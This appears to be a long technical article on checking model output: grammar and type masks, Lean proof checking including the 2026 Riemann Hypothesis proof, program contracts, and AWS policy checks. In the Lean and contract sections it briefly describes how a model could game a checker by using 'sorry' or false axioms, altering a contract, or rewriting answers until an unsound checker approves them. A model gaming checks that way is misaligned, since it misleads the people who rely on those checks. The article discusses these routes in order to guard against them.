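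JSON in general allows lists inside lists to any depth, and no fixed number of states can keep track of how many brackets are open. Describing it takes a context-free grammar, and the parser also needs a stack, which lists the brackets still to be closed. Standard algorithms decide whether a string fits a context-free grammar in a number of steps that grows at most with the cube of the string's length. Masking depends on whether an unfinished text can be completed, which is also decidable because another context-free grammar can describe all the beginnings of the original grammar's strings.

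Rice's theorem doesn't apply either, since being well formed is a property of the text. Constrained decoding only has to determine whether one particular text can be completed, so it avoids the undecidable questions about context-free grammars, such as whether two of them generate the same strings.

### Types in an unfinished program

Grammars remove few of the errors that stop generated programs from compiling. In the TypeScript code that Mündler and colleagues collected from six models, only 6 per cent of compilation errors were errors of syntax. The other 94 per cent broke the rules about types, for example by passing a number to a function that requires text. (TypeScript is a version of the web language JavaScript with added type rules.)

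An ordinary type checker doesn't help during generation because it is designed for finished programs and would report an error in almost any unfinished one. Mündler and colleagues built a checker that analyzes a program as the model writes it and determines whether some continuation would satisfy the type rules. It records which variables and functions the program has declared, their types, and the type the current function must return.

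Suppose the program has declared `num` as a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires text, so closing the bracket here would be an error. But `num` might be the start of a longer expression, so the checker searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that turn one type into another. Starting from "number", it finds the member function `toString`, and calling that function leads to "text". The checker therefore permits `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`, which CodeLlama 34B had produced without the constraint.

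The search could go on forever because every TypeScript function has a member `valueOf`, itself a function that returns the original one, which lets the search keep building more complicated types. Mündler and colleagues make the search stop by abandoning most types that are more complicated than both the starting type and the target. The checker is therefore sound but incomplete, like the termination checker for counting loops, and it blocks some programs that would have compiled.

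The experiment tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and of MBPP, a similar set of programming exercises. Because the checker covers only part of TypeScript, the researchers first generated every program without constraints, kept those that compiled, and generated the rest again with the checker on. When the models wrote programs from a description, this cut compilation errors by an average of 75 per cent on HumanEval and 52 per cent on MBPP, whereas a perfect syntax mask would have cut them by 9 and 5 per cent respectively.

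The effect on whether programs passed their tests was much smaller, an average relative increase of 3.5 per cent in the pass rate. Qwen2.5 32B, for instance, went from 79.6 to 81.8 per cent on HumanEval. The average relative increase was 37 per cent on repairing programs that had failed to compile.

Some compilation errors remained even with the checker on. Mündler and colleagues trace them to programs that never reached the end marker. In one case, CodeLlama tried to use `sort` on a number, which has no such member. The checker steered it to `toString`, and the model then added one text operation after another until it hit the limit.

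### When the mask blocks correct answers

Keeping every program that compiled without help meant that the checker could not spoil one that was already fine. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same checker on the same six models but switched it on from the start. Unconstrained generation then produced more working programs in almost every setting. At the lowest level of randomness, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 per cent of HumanEval without the checker and 72.3 per cent with it. The constrained programs also compiled less often, 90.9 per cent against 98.1, mainly because generation sometimes ran out of time or tokens. Apart from those cases, only 0.69 per cent of constrained programs were invalid, and a checker that matched the TypeScript compiler perfectly would have reduced that to zero.

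The main cause was the checker's incompleteness. It doesn't support calling a function before the program has defined it, which TypeScript allows and models often do. In one exercise, Gemma 2 2B, writing without constraints, called a function `isPalindrome` that it defined further down. Under constraint, the checker blocked that name after the letters `is`, and the model completed them as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 unconstrained programs from this model that compiled.

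Biagiola and colleagues tested a complete checker by enforcing the full grammar of TOML, a simple format for configuration files. The share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3 to 48.1 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3 to 41.3 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5 per cent for a newer model with 80 billion parameters, because that model already made almost no syntax errors.

They then changed one rule, forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. Every file can be written without that space, so the rule excluded no content. But the largest model's score fell from 62.5 to 1.9 per cent, and nearly all its attempts ran out of time or tokens. Blocking the model's usual way of writing something can push it into text so unlike its training data that it doesn't recover. Training the model to satisfy the checker helps. In the TypeScript experiment, it closed the gap between constrained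 and unconstrained results on HumanEval for Gemma, but not for Qwen.

### Tokens that cross boundaries

Grammar rules apply to characters, but a token may contain several characters and span more than one part of the grammar. The token `"}`, for example, closes a string and the object that contains it. A mask that permits only tokens that fit within one part blocks this token, so the model has to write the two characters separately, a sequence that may be rare in its training data. Mündler and colleagues avoid the problem with a checker that reads each token character by character, so it works with any vocabulary.

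When the type checker ran on the whole vocabulary at every step, no exercise finished within five minutes. The solution is to pick a token before checking it and, if it fails, set its probability to zero and pick again. This gives the same probabilities as a full mask. With Gemma 2 2B, the first choice passed 99.4 per cent of the time. Across the six models, the typical time per program rose by 39 per cent on HumanEval and 52 per cent on MBPP.

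### How masking distorts the model's probabilities

Masking also changes how often the model produces each valid output. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which the grammar accepts only 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose that without the mask, the model is equally likely to produce any five-digit string. Among valid outputs, 00000 should then turn up 1 time in 17. But either first digit can lead to a valid string, so the mask allows both, and half of all outputs start with 0. After a 0, the mask forces the other four digits to be 0, so 00000 turns up half the time.

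The distortion arises because the mask treats a token that leads to one valid string the same as a token that leads to sixteen. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let h(text) be the probability that the model, without the mask, would complete the text into a valid string.

**corrected probability of token v = p(v) × h(text + v) / h(text)**

In the example, h is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a first 0. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is therefore 1/2 × (1/16) ÷ (17/32), which is 1/17, as it should be. Calculating h requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that this is generally impractical.

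A layer can get the correct distribution without calculating h if it generates text freely and discards any invalid output. In the Titanic example, only 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 9.6 per cent, of attempts would be valid. Distortion doesn't affect the guarantee that every output is valid, but it can change which valid answer the user receives.

### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally do more harm. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse in JSON mode because it put the answer before the reasoning in every response. With a later model, GPT-4o mini, and a mask that enforced the full schema, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 91.7 per cent, against 94.6 for free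 text, but on the last-letter task it was 86.1 per cent, against 83.1 for free text. On classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, which sells constrained-decoding software. The company has an obvious interest, but *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a blog post by an outsider, accepts much of the rebuttal, including that the results for one model, Llama 3 8B, came mostly from poor prompts and unfair comparisons.

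Later experiments separate the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask, which Tam and colleagues had largely tested together. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that across six open-weight models the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the mask accounted for 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or nothing when only asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did very badly when a mask enforced formats other than JSON, losing 59 points on competition mathematics in XML. Letting a model answer in free text and then convert its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss.

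The newest measurements, from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Constrained Decoding*, support masking. They first prove that masking can't lower the probability of a valid answer. Masking divides that probability by the product of the shares of probability the mask keeps at each step, and those shares are never more than 1. In the Titanic example, the unmasked model writes `{"month":4}` with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072. The shares multiply to 0.096, so masking raises the probability to 0.072 ÷ 0.096 = 0.75.

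The proof requires that constrained and unconstrained decoding share the same prompt and the same reasoning before the answer, and that the mask permits the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding equalled or beat unconstrained decoding when prompts and formats matched. The most consistent gains came from masks that used some knowledge of the answer. For example, on the last-letter task with four words, a mask requiring exactly four letters raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 86.8 to 89.9 per cent.

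These results conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software can't read it in the required format, so part of the mask's advantage is that its output is readable. Lee and colleagues also tried to recover answers from malformed output, which is a better test of reasoning but a worse guide to what a program that requires JSON will receive. The losses that Biagiola and colleagues measured don't contradict the proof, because their checker blocked many correct programs. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, used causal inference, a set of statistical methods for separating cause from coincidence. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that the study found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

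The proof doesn't cover masks on the reasoning itself, and these masks may block a good line of thought. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped, but it made Qwen3.5-4B 6.6 per cent less accurate on a set of competition mathematics problems. On present evidence, the safest design is to let the model reason freely and mask only the final answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, adding a masked answer after free reasoning took fewer than 15 extra tokens.

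### A date, but not the right date

In the Titanic example, the layer releases `{"month":5}` a quarter of the time. The ship sank in April, but 5 is a month, so the output is valid. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema" and considers it a greater concern than broken JSON in small models. Broken JSON makes the receiving program stop, whereas a wrong month in valid JSON is saved to the database without an error.

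A mask can even cause an error when the model would otherwise have abstained. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among the twelve months. The schema doesn't allow "I don't know", so the mask removes it and the output is a guessed month. Adding a permitted value such as `null`, which JSON uses for missing data, lets the model abstain but doesn't ensure that it will.

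Tighter schemas exclude more errors. A schema for full dates can rule out 31 February and, with a few more states, 29 February in non-leap years. It would still accept 15 May 1912 as the date the Titanic sank. A schema that accepted only 15 April 1912 would block that error, but the person writing it would need to know the correct date beforehand.

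## Which errors does a proof checker remove from mathematics and code written by a model?

A proof checker tests whether each step of an argument follows from earlier ones. Unlike the date schema, it therefore doesn't need anyone to know the right answer in advance, and it can verify a proof of something nobody knew before, even if a language model wrote the proof.

### A proof's route through Lean

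Here is a theorem in Lean with a correct proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof as data and the statement it proves as its type, much as "number" is the type of 7. A proof of "p and q" is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The proof above is a function that takes a pair, calls its parts `hp` and `hq`, and returns them in the opposite order.

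A model might write this instead:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hp, hq⟩
```

The first part of the returned pair should prove q, but `hp` proves p. Lean reports a type mismatch and rejects this proof, although the theorem is true.

Writing out such functions takes a lot of work for longer proofs, so people and models mostly use tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to build the proof. *Lean (proof assistant)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, proves the same theorem with tactics. One command splits the goal "q and p" into two smaller goals, and two more commands prove them. Another version uses the single command `grind`, which finds the whole proof using techniques from SMT solvers.

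Lean translates the tactics into a proof term, a complete formal proof like the function above. The kernel then checks that the term has the type given in the statement, whether the term came from a person, a model or a tactic. A bug in `grind` can therefore waste time but can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

The last step is to list the axioms that the proof uses, with the command `#print axioms`. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, relies on three standard axioms, as the company noze explains in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. An author can declare others, including false ones, or write `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts, with a warning, as a proof of anything. Both appear in the list. A model that only has to make a file compile could use either trick, so a verification layer must also reject any proof with an unexpected axiom.

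**If the checker is sound, every theorem it accepts follows from the listed axioms.**

A proof checker eliminates invalid inference from the stated axioms to the stated theorem. Such errors include forgotten cases, circular arguments, and theorems applied where their conditions don't hold. They also include a mistake typical of language models, citing a plausible theorem that doesn't exist. Lean reports an error when it can't find the theorem's name. The checker doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means what its reader thinks it means.

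### Fermat and Riemann

The same kernel can check proofs far too long for anyone to read. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The work took eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents produced 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a community project to formalize the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself. He said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians have known that the theorem is true since they accepted Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s.

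The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, had no accepted proof. It is about the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at every negative even integer, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If this is true, the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be, and mathematicians can accurately estimate how many there are below a given number.

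On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. Alpöge released only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. He said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The code also proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

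The Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis correct the next day. Their joint statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), describes how they checked that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the real Riemann Hypothesis and not something easier under the same name. Mathlib already contained a formal version, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose a convenient statement. The communities wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to the statement in that file.

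Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export, a file that contains the raw proof. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, some written by other developers and in other programming languages, accepted the export. Since the export can't run any code, nothing malicious in Alpöge's files could have interfered with these checks. Using several checkers matters because any one of them can have bugs. For example, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that allowed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

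Other mathematicians repeated the checks. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all the files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, nanoda, accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose proof he was checking, but the results came from the kernels, and he published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Andrew Sutherland's checks at MIT included a rebuild of the project on a machine with no network connection, which exactly reproduced the export of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

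Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. This is a fair summary of the evidence that the individual steps are valid. The bugs would also have to let through the same invalid proof, which is much less likely than each program having some bug.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. Rewriting a long proof normally risks introducing mistakes, but the kernels could check the new version from scratch. An analysis described in IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of the original, and that the rest built the mathematical tools it needed.

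### What remains before general acceptance

No mathematician had read even the shorter version in full when Sernau released it. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Rubinstein has begun a conventional account with the help of several AI systems. His draft of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen other claims, none of which it fully proves. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which also relied heavily on AI and which no one had yet fully and independently reviewed.

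The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its requirements include publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science (2026). The institute calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects the route to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

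Most of this work would add more understanding than certainty. Human referees also miss errors in long proofs, and several independent kernels are probably more reliable at checking individual steps. But a kernel's acceptance doesn't show why the theorem is true or which new ideas would be useful elsewhere.

A result can still be uncertain after a kernel has accepted it. On 29 November the organization Axiom Math announced a version of the proof for a wider family of zeta functions. According to Root.cz, an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and that it uses three extra axioms, which stand for theorems from the mathematical literature. Lean has therefore verified only that the result holds if those axioms are true. Somebody still has to check that the axioms match the published theorems.

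### Contracts, invariants and proof obligations

For a program, the statement to prove is usually a contract. A contract has a precondition, which says what inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which says what must be true of its output. This program divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction:

```
divide(a, b):
    requires a >= 0 and b > 0
    ensures  a = q * b + r and 0 <= r < b

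    q = 0
    r = a
    while r >= b:
        invariant a = q * b + r and r >= 0
        r = r - b
        q = q + 1
    return q, r
```

The precondition follows `requires` and the postcondition follows `ensures`. If a is 7 and b is 3, the program returns q = 2 and r = 1, because 7 is 2 × 3 with 1 left over.

A verifier can't try every input, and it doesn't know in advance how often the loop will run. It uses the loop invariant, a claim that must be true before the loop starts and after every pass. The verifier turns the program into four proof obligations, which are formulas that it has to prove:

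- Before the loop, q is 0 and r is a, so a = 0 × b + a and a ≥ 0.
- If the invariant is true and r ≥ b, it is still true after another pass. The new values give (q + 1) × b + (r − b), which equals q × b + r, and r − b is at least 0.
- If the invariant is true and the loop has ended, then r < b, so the postcondition is true.
- The loop ends, because r decreases by b on each pass and never becomes negative.

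Together these show that the program meets its contract for every permitted input. Suppose a model had written `while r > b` instead. The program would still divide 7 by 3 correctly, so a test on those numbers would pass. But the loop could end with r equal to b, so the third proof would fail. A solver could give 6 divided by 3 as a counterexample, for which the program returns 1 with remainder 3.

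The model may also write the invariant, because a wrong invariant can't make an incorrect program pass. If the invariant were "a = q × b", the first obligation would fail for any a above 0. If it were only "r ≥ 0", the third would fail because the invariant would no longer connect q to a. But the model must not be able to change the contract, just as it could not change the statement it had to prove in LLM2Cert.

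This eliminates every violation of the contract on inputs that meet the precondition. Lean's chief architect describes a larger example, in which a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data (de Moura, 2026). The theorem covers every compression level, but only inputs smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. It sets no requirement for speed or compressed size, so a program that left all data unchanged in both directions would satisfy the same property.

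### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny is a programming language with built-in contracts and invariants, and Verus adds them to Rust. Both automatically generate the proof obligations and send them to an SMT solver, usually Z3. The author adds hints where the solver can't complete a proof. In Lean, the author has to supply a proof of each obligation, though tactics can generate much of it. The kernel then checks the resulting proof term, so the user doesn't have to trust a large solver.

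*AlgoVeri* (2026) tested how much this matters to a model. The benchmark contains 77 classical algorithms with the same contracts in all three languages. The model receives the contract and must write both the program and whatever the verifier needs to accept it. These were the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the proofs | SMT solver, with hints | SMT solver, with hints | The model, with tactics |
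| What accepts them | Verifier and solver | Verifier and solver | Kernel |
| Tasks solved | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Dafny's solver handled many steps that the model had to prove itself in Lean. Verus also uses a solver, but its programs must obey Rust's strict memory rules. Letting the model retry after an error message roughly tripled its success rate in Dafny.

*Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) did much better in Lean on a different task, in which the system receives a finished program with its specification and has to write only the proof. Its model, which is small by current standards at 8 billion parameters, breaks the goal into simpler lemmas and then tries to prove each of them. It proved about 62 per cent of 427 tasks from three benchmarks, 2.6 times as many as the best earlier system in the comparison. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 7.8 per cent in *AlgoVeri*, where the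 model also had to write the program.

Both papers are from early 2026, and the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis later that year suggest that the best models have since become far better at Lean. But those proofs came from huge, concentrated efforts, so they don't show how often models succeed on ordinary programs.

Some projects already apply these methods to working software. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where Aristotle and another AI prover work on the proof obligations. The kernel's guarantee covers the original Rust code only if the translation is faithful. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow in which agents study a codebase, write specifications and try to prove them with almost no human involvement. It produced more than 1,200 theorems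 on three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

### What undecidability looks like in practice

The division program multiplies two variables, q and b. Presburger arithmetic, which has no such multiplication, is decidable, but adding it makes the theory undecidable. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. An SMT solver therefore can't settle every proof obligation that contains products of variables. The obligations above are easy because the products cancel. On harder ones the solver may return "unknown" or run until its time limit.

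After a timeout, the layer can't determine whether the program violates its contract, the invariant is too weak, or the obligation is true but too hard for the solver. It rejects the program in all three cases, which can reduce coverage but doesn't affect soundness. Another tool may then succeed, as when LLM2Cert sent its cosine inequality to a model that wrote Lean proofs.

Lean has a similar problem. A search for a proof can fail because the statement is false, because it has no proof from the axioms, or because the search stopped too early. The layer can also search for a proof of the negation, but by Gödel's first theorem, there are statements for which both searches will fail. Failure is only weak evidence that a statement is one of these. Attempts to prove the Riemann Hypothesis failed for 167 years before it was proved from Lean's standard axioms.

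Even Lean's kernel is incomplete, meaning that it can reject a term that the theory allows. It has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and Mario Carneiro proved in *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019) that no algorithm can always do this. The kernel's method misses some of these equalities, and when that leads it to reject a valid term, the proof's author has to spell out more of the steps.

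Most failures on present benchmarks happen because the model doesn't find a program and proof that the checker will accept. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, failed on more than 90 per cent of the textbook algorithms in *AlgoVeri* when using Lean. Undecidability can't explain these failures, because people have long known how to prove such algorithms correct. Better models and tools can reduce failures of this kind.

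### Do proofs remove bugs from real software?

A proof about a program relies on a mathematical description of the programming language and the computer. If that description is wrong, a verified program could still behave incorrectly. The best-known test of this risk involves compilers.

CompCert, the project behind Leroy's result about verified validators, is a C compiler. Its main stages are proved in Rocq to produce code that behaves as the source program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues compared CompCert with ordinary compilers, including GCC and LLVM. They built Csmith, which generates random C programs whose meaning the language standard fully determines. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

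Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including an early version of CompCert, produced wrong code for some valid program without warning. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts that its proof didn't cover, such as the front end, which reads the source text. The researchers found bugs in the middle stages, which optimize the program, of every other compiler, but none in those of CompCert. After CompCert's developers fixed the front end, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong-code bugs.

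CompCert performed fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so it had fewer places for bugs, and random testing can't show that a compiler has none. But the location of the bugs is strong evidence that the proof prevented bugs, because the same team wrote both the verified and the unverified parts.

The researchers also found that the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a 16-bit instruction field. For programs that needed a lot of memory for local variables, CompCert generated instructions containing a number too large for that field, and the proof did not rule them out. The assembler, the next program in the chain, detected the oversized number and stopped.

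## Does a proof of a formal statement guarantee the sentence a person reads?

CompCert's model of the PowerPC omitted a size limit that the real chip has. A formal statement can similarly fail to match what somebody asked for in ordinary language. That mismatch is harder to find, because a model of a chip can be checked against the chip's manual, while a request usually comes with no such reference.

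A checker can prove that two formulas are equivalent because both have exact meanings. An English sentence must first be given an exact meaning, and that translation could be wrong. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a program that checks translations into first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some". The program derives possible readings of the sentence and certifies a translation if it is equivalent to at least one of them. A certified translation could still be wrong if the program derives a reading that the sentence doesn't allow.

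This limit comes from ambiguity in language, not from Gödel's or Turing's results. If two managers write the same sentence but mean different things by it, a translator given only the sentence can't tell which meaning is intended, so any formula it produces is wrong for at least one of them. Asking the managers what they meant would help, but unlimited computing time or a logic in which every question is decidable would not.

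### One refund rule, two formulas

Ryanair's refund policy tells passengers that they "may be entitled for a refund" if their departure is delayed by at least 5 hours. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, point out that this leaves open whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can also claim. Elsewhere the policy says explicitly that a refund is only for people who didn't travel. Here are two ways to write the rule formally:

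```
Reading A: refund = (delay >= 5)
Reading B: refund = (delay >= 5 and not travelled)
```

A passenger's flight leaves six hours late and she takes it. A chatbot tells her that she is entitled to a refund. Under reading A, the checker finds that 6 is at least 5 and accepts the answer. Under reading B, it finds that she travelled and rejects the answer. Both calculations are correct, and both are trivially decidable. A program like the one in *FOL-Proof* could certify either formula, because the sentence allows both readings. (Both formulas also ignore the word "may".)

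The airline could settle the matter by declaring one of the formulas the official rule. Its staff would then have nothing to interpret, but passengers would still read the English.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that checks chatbot answers against policies of this kind. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, describe how it works. A program first splits the policy document into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables, such as the length of the delay, and logical rules that connect them. The program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The customer can inspect the rules, test them on examples and correct them.

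A mistake at this stage affects every later answer. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns about rules that consist of a bare assertion, such as `eligibleForParentalLeave`. That rule makes everybody eligible for parental leave, whatever conditions the original document set.

To check an answer, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver compares the translations, and by default the system goes ahead only if all three agree. The solver then returns one of four main verdicts:

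| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the premises and the policy |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy |

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50 for admission, or $37.50 in the low season. People over 65 get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price in credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 per cent off. Visitors also pay a 10 per cent tax on what they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether he can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that he doesn't have enough money.

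Without credits, the chatbot is right. The price is 37.50 × 0.6 + 10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. With credits, the price before tax rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, but 15 credits cover $15 of it and cost $9. He therefore spends $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, and gets in with 6 cents to spare. The solver returned "satisfiable" and gave one case of each kind. Two 2025 language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer valid. A solver is very good at finding such exceptions once the rules are written in logic.

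AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that the checks report findings but don't block anything, so an answer that fails can still reach the reader unless the customer's own software withholds it. The page also says that "valid" applies only to what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student writes that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the checks might find this valid.

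### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the post that launched the product, also promises "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations, but it doesn't define accuracy. An and colleagues report 99.4 per cent soundness, which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. A checker that is sound in the strict sense makes no wrong approvals.

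They tested the product on 563 questions and answers about published documents, using rules that no human had reviewed. They ran each test three times, which gave 1,689 decisions:

| | Answer was valid | Answer was not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

The 99.4 per cent figure comes from counting 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, or 0.6 per cent. But the product approved only 179 answers, so 5.6 per cent of its approvals were wrong, or about 1 in 18. It approved 14.9 per cent of the valid answers. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4 per cent.

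An and colleagues publish all these figures and acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. A checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. They chose this measure because companies that run chatbots reasonably want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. A customer who has received an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which was 1 in 18. Even that figure depends on the test set, where about a third of the answers were wrong and most of the wrong ones were mechanically altered versions of right ones.

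Comparing three translations instead of using only one cut the product's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halved the number of valid answers approved. On Ryanair's policy, wrong approvals fell from 2 of 13 to none of 20 after people spent several hours correcting the rules. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if one approval in ten were wrong, 20 correct ones in a row would still happen about 12 per cent of the time, and the reviewers had already seen some of the test cases.

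When the checks don't approve an answer, a model can use the feedback to rewrite it, but if the checker is unsound, repeated attempts can get a wrong answer approved. An and colleagues tried this with 14 questions that the documents didn't answer. After up to ten rewrites, the checks approved one answer, while four purely model-based judges each approved between 9 and 14.

### How often do translations go wrong?

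Even mathematics can be mistranslated, though it should be easier to translate than refund policies because mathematicians try to write precisely. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is bounded and includes its boundary points.) One faulty translation omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes the statement false because a function on the empty set has no maximum. Another puts "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order, which gives "for every point y in the set there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x)". This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

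The second mistake is more dangerous because a model can prove the trivial statement immediately, whereas the layer abstains on the false one because Lean will not accept a proof of it. A layer that searches for proofs therefore tends to release the mistranslations that make a problem easier. Suppose a model translates 90 of 100 hard problems correctly and turns the other 10 into trivial statements. If it then proves all 10 trivial statements but only 5 of the correct translations, 10 of the 15 released proofs are proofs of the wrong statement.

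*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent measurements. Eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For the best system, an agent built on GPT-5.2 with search tools and Lean's error messages, 87.2 per cent of translations compiled but only 57.7 per cent passed. Human reviewers examined all 67 that compiled but failed, and a majority confirmed that 54 were mistranslated, which is 24 per cent of the original 227.

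One of the 54 concerned sets of matrices. The textbook claims that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, assuming that every matrix in the set has an inverse. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's library defines its inverse to be the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. The translation looks right, and the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

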